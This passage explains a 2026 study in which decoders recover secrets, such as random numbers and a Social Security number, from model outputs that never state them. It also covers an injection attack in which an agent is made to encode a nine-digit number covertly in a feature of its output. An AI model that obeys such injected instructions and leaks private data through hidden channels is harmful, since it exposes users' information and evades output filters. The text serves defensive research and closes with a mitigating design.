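The output y depends on everything in C, including parts the model was instructed to keep secret, so it can also reveal information about the context to people who read it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) asked whether an observer could work out such a secret from answers that never mention it.

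The researchers gave eight commercial models a random number and an instruction never to reveal it, then sent them harmless, unrelated requests. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. The researchers then trained a decoder for each model on answers produced with secrets they had chosen. In effect, the decoder learns how probable each answer is under each possible secret, then picks the secret that makes the observed answers most probable. It infers C from y, much as the model infers the task from C in the Bayesian account.

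The best decoder recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% by chance. For eight-digit secrets, it got 41% of Gemini's individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast never leaked more than chance at four digits or more. More capable models generally leaked more.

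Fairoze and colleagues think the leak comes mainly from suppression, in which the model avoids the value it has to protect. Suppose a secret digit is 7, and when asked for random digits, the model never writes a 7 but uses the other nine equally often. After 30 digits, each of the other digits has only a 3% chance of not having appeared, so the missing 7 stands out.

The measurements fit this explanation. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. For Opus 4.6, the decoder got 5% of digits right when the instruction was one line and 64% when it was a long confidentiality policy. In an open model, OLMo 3 32B, the decoder's uncertainty about the secret fell from 2.91 bits before post-training to 1.37 bits after. Training a model to follow instructions can therefore make it leak more, even as it gets better at refusing to state the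 secret.

The attack requires the observer to know which model is in use and how long the secret is, and the instruction must name the value to protect. A general instruction to be discreet gave the decoder nothing to detect. The secrets in the basic experiment were random numbers, but a similar decoder could infer facts such as health conditions from routine answers based on a user's stored memories. It did this considerably better than a language model that looked for disclosures in the text.

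An attacker who can also inject instructions does better. Fairoze and colleagues trained an attacker to make an agent encode a nine-digit US Social Security number in an agreed feature of its output. The attacker recovered the whole number in about 74% of trials with Opus 4.6 and about 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though neither model ever gave the number when asked directly.

A filter that searches outputs for the number would not catch this. A safer design keeps the number out of C, so the model never reads it. The harness can store the number and insert it into a form or tool call when an approved action requires it.
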